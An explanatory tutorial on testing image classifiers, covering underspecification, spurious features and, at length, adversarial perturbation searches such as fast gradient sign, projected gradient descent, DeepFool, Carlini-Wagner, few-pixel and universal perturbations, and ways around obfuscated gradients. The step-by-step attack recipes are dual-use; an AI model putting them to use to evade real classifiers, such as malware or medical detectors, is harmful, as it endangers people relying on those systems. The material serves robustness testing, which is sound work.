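# Testing an image classifier with adversarial perturbations, sensitivity analysis and training-data analysis

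## What is tested and the three questions asked of it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "malignant". Engineers write the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure fits the numbers in it, often millions of them, to a collection of labelled example pictures. Many classifiers are part of larger systems, such as a car's driving software, whose other parts people wrote by hand. The classifier is then a learned component, meaning that its behaviour came from data rather than a rule someone wrote. An inspector who reads its code learns almost nothing about what it will do with a given picture, and so has to experiment.

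Three kinds of experiment are commonly used to test an image classifier, and all of them work on the same mathematical object. A tester can search for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when parts of the picture vary. Training-data analysis looks for the origin of a behaviour in the training pictures and their labels.

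### From picture to answer

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels holds 784 brightness values. A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 224 by 224 image, a common size for classifiers, holds 150,528. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to a range from 0 for black to 1 for white. The values, listed in a fixed order, form a vector x, which is a point in a space with one dimension per value. Changing the picture slightly moves the point a short distance in that space.

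From x the classifier calculates one number for each class, the score (or logit), and the highest score wins. The simplest way to get a score is to multiply every pixel by a weight, add up the results and add a constant:

S_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c

Here c is the class, w_c its list of weights and b_c its constant. A neural network arranges many such sums in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear functions, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum for each class, plus a constant. θ stands for all the weights and constants in the network.

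Most classifiers also convert scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes k. If there are two classes, with scores of 3 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to study what drives one particular class.

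The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. Between classes a and b, it consists of the points where S_a(x) = S_b(x) and no other class scores higher. If the scores are weighted sums, this boundary is flat, like a plane cutting through a room. A neural network's boundary can have almost any shape, and nobody can draw it in 150,528 dimensions, so testers probe it by starting from particular pictures.

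### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on an example, and the name for that measure is the loss. The usual choice is L = −log P_y, where y is the correct label. In the two-class case above, the loss is about 0.05 if the higher-scoring class is the right one and about 3.05 if it is the other. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples z_1, …, z_n as small as possible:

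θ(D) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

D is the training data, both pictures and labels. The search starts from random weights. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight (the gradient of the loss with respect to θ), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large network repeats this step many thousands of times and seldom reaches a true minimum. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a small digit classifier for 500,000 steps, and its loss still fell from 0.14 to 0.12 over the next 500,000.

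The same calculus works with the weights held still and the pixels free to move. The input gradient, ∇ₓS_c(x), is the list of rates at which a score changes as each pixel changes slightly. (A tester can equally take the gradient of the loss.) For a small change δ to the picture,

S_c(x + δ) ≈ S_c(x) + ∇ₓS_c(x) · δ

When the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the input gradient is the weight vector w_c for every picture, and the formula is exact. In a neural network, the gradient varies between pictures, and the formula is accurate only near the picture where the gradient was computed. One backward pass through the network gives the score's rate of change with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the largest entries in the gradient can be read as marking either the pixels that matter most to the score or the pixels where the smallest change has the most effect.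 Sensitivity analysis uses the first reading, and the search for adversarial perturbations uses the second.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers normally judge a classifier on a test set of labelled pictures kept out of training. Accuracy on the test set is a good estimate of average accuracy on future pictures from the same source, but not of anything else. A typical test set holds some thousands of pictures, while the number of possible 784-pixel greyscale images, at 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 1,889 digits. Most of the others are noise that no camera will ever produce, but they also include every slightly altered copy of every test picture and every scene that the collectors of the data did not photograph.

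In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how differently networks with nearly the same test accuracy can behave. They trained the same 50-layer network 50 times on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test was almost useless for predicting its rank on the pixelated pictures. The spread depended a good deal on the alteration, and for changes of brightness it was only 0.3 points. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random initialisation, also diverged more on photographs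 from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and by more than the smaller sample would easily explain.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and training produces an arbitrary one of them. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this idea to comparisons of medical-imaging models, where variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

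A different fault comes from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already suspected. The ink is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A test set from the same source cannot expose such a fault, since in the skin-cancer case the test images also have ink around the cancers. Retraining with a new seed may well fix a fault caused by underspecification, but there is no reason to expect it to fix one that comes from the data.

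Higher accuracy can come at the expense of other properties that people want. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures. Some had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures perturbed to be hard for the current model, with new perturbations found at each step. This training made classifiers more resistant to perturbation, but they became less accurate on ordinary pictures and treated the classes less evenly. Ranking classifiers with and without this training by accuracy alone would therefore put the more fragile ones first. Hesse and colleagues warn that each of their measures is only a proxy for the property it stands for, and the same caution applies to most of the numbers a tester can produce.

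### Three questions from one expression

The whole arrangement fits into a short expression for the output:

f(x; θ(D))

The classifier uses its weights θ to classify a picture x, and it learned those weights from the training data D. θ also depends on the random seed and the training settings, which the notation leaves out, though the 50 networks above show that they can matter. A tester can change x while keeping θ fixed, or change D and thereby change θ. This leads to three questions.

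- Which nearby x changes the answer? The tester looks for a δ such that the classifier gives a wrong answer at x + δ, with δ no larger than a stated limit, the perturbation budget ε. The result is an actual altered picture, or a failure to find one.
- Which parts of x does the output depend on? The tester varies single pixels or regions and records how much f moves, near one picture or on average over many. The result is a number for each part.
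- Which parts of D made it so? The tester keeps x fixed and compares f(x; θ(D)) with f(x; θ(D′)), where D′ is the training set without certain examples. The result is a number for each example, or for each group of them.

Varying x to find the worst case differs from varying it to measure importance, even when both start from the input gradient. Neither shows how the training data shaped θ. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. Both labelled a certain fish correctly, but different training images mattered to each result. For one classifier, which compares pictures pixel by pixel, the images that mattered were those whose pixels were close to the test picture's. For the other, a neural network, the most helpful images showed the distinctive features of clownfish, and some pictures of dogs also helped a great deal.

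Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that explaining an output by its input and explaining it by its training data use largely the same techniques: removing something and observing how the output changes, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model. This is a fair description of the mathematics, although the research communities developed separately.

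Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe adversarial perturbations in neural networks empirically, in 2013, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files so that classifiers would not detect them.

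Sensitivity analysis of neural networks dates back to at least 1994. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) cites work from that year and 1995 that used the partial derivatives of a network's outputs to find which inputs mattered. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used the gradient of the class probability to explain single decisions. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient of the score as an image called a saliency map.

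The study of training data goes back to robust statistics. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) attributes influence functions to Jaeckel (1972) and Hampel (1974). These functions estimate how a fitted result changes when one data point is given slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang brought them to modern image classifiers in 2017.

### What access each method needs

The access an owner grants limits which questions a tester can ask. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester submits inputs and observes outputs, from white-box access, where the tester also has the weights, internal activations and gradients. Grey-box access lies between them. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the system was developed, including its training data.

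| Method | Least access that works | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search for adversarial perturbations | Queries | Gradients, which show directly which way to change each pixel |
| Sensitivity analysis | Queries, at least one for each part varied | Gradients, which cover all pixels in one backward pass |
| Data audit (inspecting the training set itself) | Training data | The model, to check whether a suspicious pattern affects its answers |
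| Data attribution (estimating the effect of removing examples) | Training data, with either gradients or the means to retrain | Both together, so that retraining can check the estimates |

Anyone who holds a trained model's weights θ can run any query and compute any gradient, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights strictly above access to output probabilities, and that above plain queries. Access to the weights does not include access to the training data D, because nobody can in general recover D from θ. A company that buys a classifier with its weights can therefore study the effect of the input x as closely as it likes and still have no way to trace a fault to its source in the training data.

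A tester without access to the classifier's gradients can use those of a substitute model. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the type of classifier but not its weights. The attacker gathers similar data, has the target classifier label it, and trains the substitute on those labels. Data attribution relies on approximations in practice, because measuring the exact effect of every example in a training set of a million would take a million training runs.

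### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to work by hand makes all this concrete. It takes greyscale pictures of 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and sorts them into two classes, A and B. Since only the difference between two scores matters, it needs just one:

s(x) = w · x + b

A positive score means class A, a negative score means class B, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where w · x + b = 0. The training data D consists of 100 pictures of each class. Training means averaging each hundred pixel by pixel and subtracting:

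w = (mean image of class A) − (mean image of class B)

The constant b stays fixed, so the data affects the classifier only through w. This recipe also fits the general account of training, because it gives the weights that minimize a loss. The loss is ½ w·w − w·(m_A − m_B), where m_A and m_B are the mean images of A and B. It falls as the average score of A's pictures rises relative to that of B's, and it rises as the weights grow. Its gradient with respect to w is w − (m_A − m_B), which is zero only when w equals the difference of the means.

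In this data, each pixel is on average 0.05 brighter or 0.05 darker in class A than in class B, so each weight is +0.05 or −0.05. No real collection of pictures would be this uniform, but it keeps the arithmetic short. A linear classifier is complex enough for the purpose, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers suffer from adversarial perturbations just as deep networks do.

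One test picture from class A is mid-grey, with all its pixels close to 0.5, so each can go up or down. Its score is +3, so the classifier is right, and softmax would put the probability of A at about 95%. The input gradient is w for every picture. Raising one pixel by 0.1 changes the score by 0.005. Turning that pixel fully black or fully white changes it by about 0.025, less than a hundredth of the change needed to bring the score to zero. To find out what one training picture of class A contributed, a tester can retrain without it by averaging the other 99, subtracting the mean of class B again, and scoring the test picture with the new weights.

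## Finding a small change that flips the classification

Changing any single pixel cannot flip the toy classifier's answer on the grey test picture, but small changes to many pixels can. A search for an adversarial perturbation determines whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. It starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly, since a misclassified picture needs no perturbation. Before calculating anything, the tester must decide which wrong answers count as success, how to measure the size of a change, and how large a change to allow, and readers need to know all three to interpret the success rate.

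### Setting up the search

An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted search accepts only one that the tester names in advance, such as "benign" for a picture of a malignant lesion. Untargeted searches test whether a small change to a picture can cause any mistake, and targeted ones test whether it can cause a particular mistake, perhaps the dangerous one. Targeted searches are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had to change 48 pixels on average to get any wrong answer from an ImageNet classifier, 410 to get a class picked at random, and 5,200 to get the class that was initially least probable.

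Untargeted searches tend to end in a class that the classifier already ranked highly. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) ran 16 untargeted searches against four ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. In 52.2% of the 64,000 results, the new class was the one ranked second for the original photograph. A pair of jeans was classified as a miniskirt in 63 of 64 results. Some untargeted successes are therefore confusions that matter little in practice, so a tester should record which wrong class each search produces as well as the number of successes.

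The size of a perturbation δ is its norm, and three norms are in common use.

- The largest change to any one pixel, written ‖δ‖∞. Every pixel may change by up to the limit, so this norm tests for faint patterns spread over the whole picture.
- The Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Large changes in one region are possible if the rest of the picture stays nearly as it was.
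- The number of pixels changed, ‖δ‖₀. Each of these pixels may change by any amount, so this norm tests for isolated specks, which a person may well notice.

A classifier can do well under one norm and badly under another. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), networks that are vulnerable to the usual faint perturbations may not be vulnerable to a change in one pixel, and the reverse also happens. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) tested networks under both kinds of limit and concluded that the largest change per pixel may not be enough to judge a network. None of the three norms matches human eyesight. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left is almost invisible, but it can be a large change under all three.

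The remaining choice is the perturbation budget ε. Testers often use 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixels, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For colour photographs, a common budget is 8 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.03. The MNIST budget can be larger because the pixels are nearly all black or white, so a digit stays readable even when their values change substantially. Even for MNIST, a budget above 0.5 is too large, because a search can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. No classifier can do well on such pictures, so the 70% accuracy an earlier study reported at a budget of 0.7 must mean that its search was weak.

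Euclidean budgets also have to grow with the size of the picture. Jung and colleagues allowed a Euclidean length of 560 grey levels for pictures 224 pixels wide and 750 for pictures 299 pixels wide, but kept their limit per pixel at 8 for both. Counts of changed pixels in colour pictures can be misread, because some authors count a pixel once and others count its red, green and blue values separately.

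With a fixed budget for the size of the change, a tester records whether the search flips each picture's classification. The share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the search is its robust accuracy. A tester can instead look for the smallest change that flips each picture's classification and record its size as a distance. The distances contain more information, but they usually take longer to compute.

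### One step along the gradient

The fastest search follows from the linear approximation that holds for small changes to the input. Let L be the loss for the correct label and g = ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ = L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The tester wants the loss to rise as far as possible while no δ_i goes beyond ±ε. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel, so the best choice for each pixel does not depend on the others. Where g_i is positive, the pixel should go up by the full ε, and where it is negative, down by the full ε. In one line,

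δ = ε · sign(g)

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε Σ|g_i|. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs a single backward pass through the network. For a named target class, the tester takes the gradient of the target's loss and steps the other way, δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL_target), so that the target becomes more likely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two formulas side by side. Either way, any pixel that leaves the range 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end of it.

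If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, the best direction is the gradient itself, δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, and pixels with small gradients hardly change. Taking the sign ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries, because when the limit applies to each pixel separately, changing an unimportant pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

On the toy classifier, the method can be worked by hand. The loss for class A rises when the score s(x) falls, so the sign of the gradient is the opposite of the sign of w. Every pixel with a weight of +0.05 gets darker by ε, and every pixel with a weight of −0.05 gets brighter by ε. The absolute weights sum to 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, and the test picture started at +3, so

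s(x + δ) = 3 − 39.2 ε

The score reaches zero at ε = 3/39.2 = 0.0765, about 19.5 of 255 grey levels, and a slightly larger ε flips the classification to B. If the picture has to be saved in whole grey levels, a change of 19 levels leaves the score at about +0.08, and a change of 20 lowers it to about −0.07. At twice the threshold, about 39 levels, the score is −3 and the classifier gives B the same 95% it first gave A.

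For a linear classifier with two classes, this calculation is exact. No perturbation of 19 levels or less per pixel can flip this picture's classification, because changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the score by at most 39.2 ε. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so a failed step doesn't rule out another perturbation of the same size that flips the classification.

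In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported results on MNIST digits with each pixel changed by up to 0.25. The error rate was 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a neural network, whose answers on the perturbed digits had an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a classifier that separated threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. In the best-known example, a large ImageNet network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel. These early results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers had not been trained to resist such changes, and the changes allowed on MNIST were large.

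Carlini and Wagner describe the method as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation. When they tried every perturbation budget on ImageNet, it changed the classification to a randomly chosen class 2% of the time, while a version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

### Many small steps

One remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Projected gradient descent does this, and Mądry and colleagues made it the usual test. Despite its name, the method performs gradient ascent here, since it raises the loss. An untargeted search with a limit on the change per pixel works as follows.

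1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel of the original picture x, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. This is the starting point x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, g = ∇ₓL(x_t), using the correct label.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, giving x_t + α · sign(g).
4. Project the result back into the budget: wherever a pixel now differs from the original by more than ε, set the difference to exactly ε.
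5. Clip all pixels to the range 0 to 1. This gives x_{t+1}.
6. If the classifier's answer is now wrong, save the picture and stop. If not, go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is used up.
7. If no step succeeded, go back to step 1 with new random numbers. Count the picture as still correct only when every restart has failed.

For a Euclidean budget, step 3 moves along g itself, and step 4 shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. With any norm, the tester should round the final image to whole grey levels and classify it again, because rounding can undo a change in classification that barely succeeded.

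The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. If the steps are too large, the search skips over perturbations that would change the classification. If there are too few, it never reaches the edge of the budget, where the most damaging perturbations often lie. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, so a pixel could move 0.4 in total, more than enough to reach the edge from its original value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of 2 grey levels in a budget of 8 and tested with 20 steps.

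Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and each climb reaches only one. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with attacks of increasing effort. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 95.6% after the fast gradient sign method was applied with a budget of 0.3. Climbing for 40 steps from one random start lowered accuracy to 93.2%, and 100 steps lowered it to 91.8%. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. The classifier and budget were the same throughout, so a robust accuracy is hard to compare with others unless the number of steps and restarts is reported.

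They also ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of a few pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The team took this as evidence that no other gradient-based search would do much better. This is reasonable evidence for those networks, but the team acknowledges that it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

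*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small reproduction, compares the fast gradient sign method with projected gradient descent over a range of budgets. Both attacks were run on a compact network trained on MNIST for two passes through the training data, with no adversarial training. Projected gradient descent used 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start.

| Budget ε | In grey levels (of 255) | Accuracy after fast gradient sign | Accuracy after projected gradient descent |
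|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 38.3 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

At 0.02 the two methods give almost the same accuracy, as expected where the linear approximation is good. At 0.15 they differ by nearly 28 points, and a tester who ran only the single step would have reported almost double the robust accuracy. Even the lower figures may be too high. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, so at budgets above 0.10 some pixels cannot get from their random starting value to the opposite edge of the allowed range. Hummel and colleagues repeated the test at 0.15 with five random seeds, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the average is stable from run to run. These results do not show how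 many pictures would survive all five starts, which is the number needed for step 7.

### The smallest change that works

Searches for the smallest change begin with a flat boundary like the toy classifier's. The shortest way to it is straight along w. The distance is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂ and the perturbation is

δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the toy classifier, ‖w‖₂ = 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, so the boundary lies 3/1.4 = 2.14 away. Each pixel moves by 0.0765, as before. The two norms give the same perturbation here only because all the weights have the same magnitude.

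*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula in an iterative search that works on neural networks. Each round treats the network as linear around the current picture. For every other class k, the search estimates the distance to that class's boundary by dividing the gap between the scores of k and the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the picture to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the classification changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that the picture crosses the boundary. The search usually took fewer than three rounds. If the limit is on the change per pixel, the search divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead, which again gives 3/39.2 for the toy classifier.

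On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's Euclidean length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method used one perturbation size for all pictures, large enough to flip the classification of 90% of them, and was not designed for the Euclidean norm. On smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were still about two to three times smaller when measured by the largest change to any pixel. However, DeepFool is a greedy algorithm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that it finds the smallest possible perturbation.

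Carlini and Wagner got closer to the minimum by spending far more computation. Their Euclidean search treats the size of the change and the success of the search as two costs, and minimises the total:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

For a target class t, with S_k standing for the scores,

f(x′) = max( max_{k≠t} S_k(x′) − S_t(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class outscores the target, and zero once the target leads. With a higher κ, the search continues until the target leads by that margin. The constant c sets the weight given to changing the classification relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the classification never changes, and if it is too large, the search overshoots the boundary and ends up further from the original than necessary. A binary search over c therefore narrows in on the smallest value that still succeeds.

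The formula for f uses raw scores instead of probabilities. Near a confidently classified picture, probabilities change so little that their gradient almost vanishes, but it grows enormously on the way to the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner tried seven formulas for f, and the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. They also rewrote each pixel as ½(tanh(u_i) + 1) and searched over u_i, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 whatever value u_i takes. This avoids clipping, which can leave a search stuck at the edge of the range.

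On CIFAR-10, their search changed the classification with perturbations whose Euclidean length averaged 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. Rounding to whole grey levels may undo perturbations this small, so the search repairs them afterwards by adjusting one pixel at a time, which never failed in their tests. A related search, which limits the change to each pixel, moved ImageNet photographs into any class they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The search takes a long time. While comparing designs, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per picture.

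### A few pixels

Gradient steps do not work directly when the limit is on the number of pixels changed, because that number changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient. On the toy classifier, we can count the pixels needed instead. Turning a mid-grey pixel fully black or white moves the score by 0.025, so changing 120 well-chosen pixels brings the score to zero, and changing one more flips the classification, for a total of about 15% of the picture.

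In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues describe a targeted search, based on saliency maps, that can flip a neural network's classification by changing few pixels. For every pixel, the search computes how fast the target class's score and the total of the other scores would change if the pixel got brighter. It looks for pixels that would raise the target's score and lower the total of the others. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so it considers pairs, in which one pixel can compensate if the other narrowly fails a condition. For each pair, let a be the combined rate of change of the target's score and b that of all the other scores. Among the pairs where a is positive and b is negative, the search picks the one with the largest −a · b. It sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the list and computes the gradients again.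 It repeats these steps until the network chooses the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The team tried this on 30,000 MNIST digits, with each of the nine wrong digits as the target. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of about 32 of each image's 784 pixels (4.02%). The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Brightening pixels worked better than darkening them.

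The method also does not scale to larger images, because a colour picture 299 pixels wide has so many pairs of values that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations. Carlini and Wagner work in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. They run their Euclidean search, freeze the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeat until the search fails. The result is the last set of pixels for which the search succeeded. On MNIST, their method changed an average of 16 pixels to reach a random target class, compared with 56 for their own implementation of the saliency-based search on the same network. It also worked on ImageNet.

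*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes a search for a single-pixel change that flips the classification. The search uses differential evolution, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 400 candidates, each made up of a pixel position and a colour. In every generation it makes 400 new candidates by combining old ones at random, and each new one replaces its parent if it raises the target class's probability more. The search stops after at most 100 generations and returns the best candidate.

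Changing one pixel flipped the classification of between 64% and 73% of pictures on three CIFAR-10 networks, but many pictures in that version of the data already had blur, noise or bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, under tighter conditions, the rates were 23% to 35%. On ImageNet, with an older network, the rate was 16%. One pixel is a larger share of a 32 by 32 picture than of an ImageNet photograph, which probably explains part of the difference. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a related search that changes five pixels but also limits how much each one changes. Its changes averaged about 19 grey levels per colour value and could be harder to see than a single conspicuous pixel.

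### One change for many pictures

All these searches start afresh for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for a single perturbation v that changes the classifier's answer on most pictures. The procedure goes through a set of training pictures repeatedly, skipping any on which v already changes the answer. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to v that changes the answer, makes that addition, and projects v back within the size limit. It stops when v changes the answer on a large enough share of the pictures.

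"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to compute a single perturbation for each of six networks, changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels. On 50,000 pictures not used in the search, these perturbations changed the networks' answers between 78% and 94% of the time. For GoogLeNet, even a perturbation computed from 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed the answer on more than 30% of new ones. These rates include changed answers on pictures that the network had already got wrong, so they are not quite the same as a loss of accuracy.

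The toy classifier also has a universal perturbation, because −ε · sign(w) lowers every picture's score by 39.2 ε if no pixel has to be clipped. It can turn A's into B's, but it only lowers the scores of B's further. Similarly, on ImageNet, most of the perturbed pictures ended up in a few dominant classes. A universal perturbation is evidence of a weakness that an attacker could exploit without computing a new perturbation for each picture.

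### Searching without gradients

A tester who can only submit pictures and see their scores can still estimate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time slightly and recording how the score changes. For the toy classifier, 785 queries recover every weight: one for the original picture and one for each pixel. A colour picture 224 pixels wide needs 150,529 queries, and for a neural network these give the gradient only at that picture. Forty steps would take about six million queries. The one-pixel search of Su and colleagues needs far fewer, at most 40,400 for each target, because it has much less to search through. If the system returns only a label, the tester can start with a picture that the classifier labels wrongly and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping each step that leaves the label wrong.

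The alternative is to compute perturbations on a substitute model, because they often transfer, or also work on the classifier under test. Universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one of their six networks changed between 39% and 74% of answers on each of the others. A higher margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's formula also improves transfer, since a perturbation that goes well past one model's boundary is more likely to cross another's.

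How well perturbations transfer, however, depends heavily on the substitute network used to create them. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Direct projected gradient descent with 20 steps reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Perturbations from an independent, adversarially trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%, and those from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. A tester who had only the ordinary copy would have measured a drop in accuracy of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 41.5 for the direct attack.

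## Judging what it means when no such change is found

When a search fails to flip a picture's classification, either no perturbation within the budget would flip it, or the search, which tries only some of them, missed one that would. The picture counts towards robust accuracy either way, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget.

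*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact share is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method is fast in general. Better searches can only lower the bound. The CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and a released version of it keeps 44.04% after AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). For one MNIST classifier, AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy under attack from 64% to zero.

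### Gradients that give no guidance

A search that follows gradients can fail when they don't point towards a higher loss, and a small change to the toy classifier can cause this. Suppose it rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before calculating the same score. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero at almost every picture, and projected gradient descent never moves from its random starting point. The random changes to the 784 pixels largely cancel out, so even a budget of 0.5 would almost never flip the label of the grey test picture. A tester who relied on this search would call the picture robust at every budget.

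Rounding has made the classification of this picture easier to flip, with a change of 14 grey levels now enough instead of 20. The pixels are all close to 0.5, so changing each by 14 levels in the right direction makes it round to 0.4 or 0.6. The score then falls by 0.1 × 39.2 = 3.92, from about +3 to about −0.9.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a classifier's design can make its gradients useless, and a remedy for each.

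- The calculation includes a step, such as rounding, whose gradient does not exist or is wrong. The tester runs the classifier forwards as usual, but on the backward pass replaces that step with a smooth function that gives similar results. Rounding returns roughly the value it was given, so the tester can ignore it on the backward pass. For the toy classifier, this recovers the gradient w.
- The classifier adds random noise, so each gradient reflects a single random draw. The tester averages the gradient over many draws.
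- The picture goes through a very long calculation, such as a clean-up procedure that repeats many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The tester searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that they only produce pictures that the clean-up leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences (methods meant to make classifiers resist perturbations) from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. Attacks designed to work around such gradients defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

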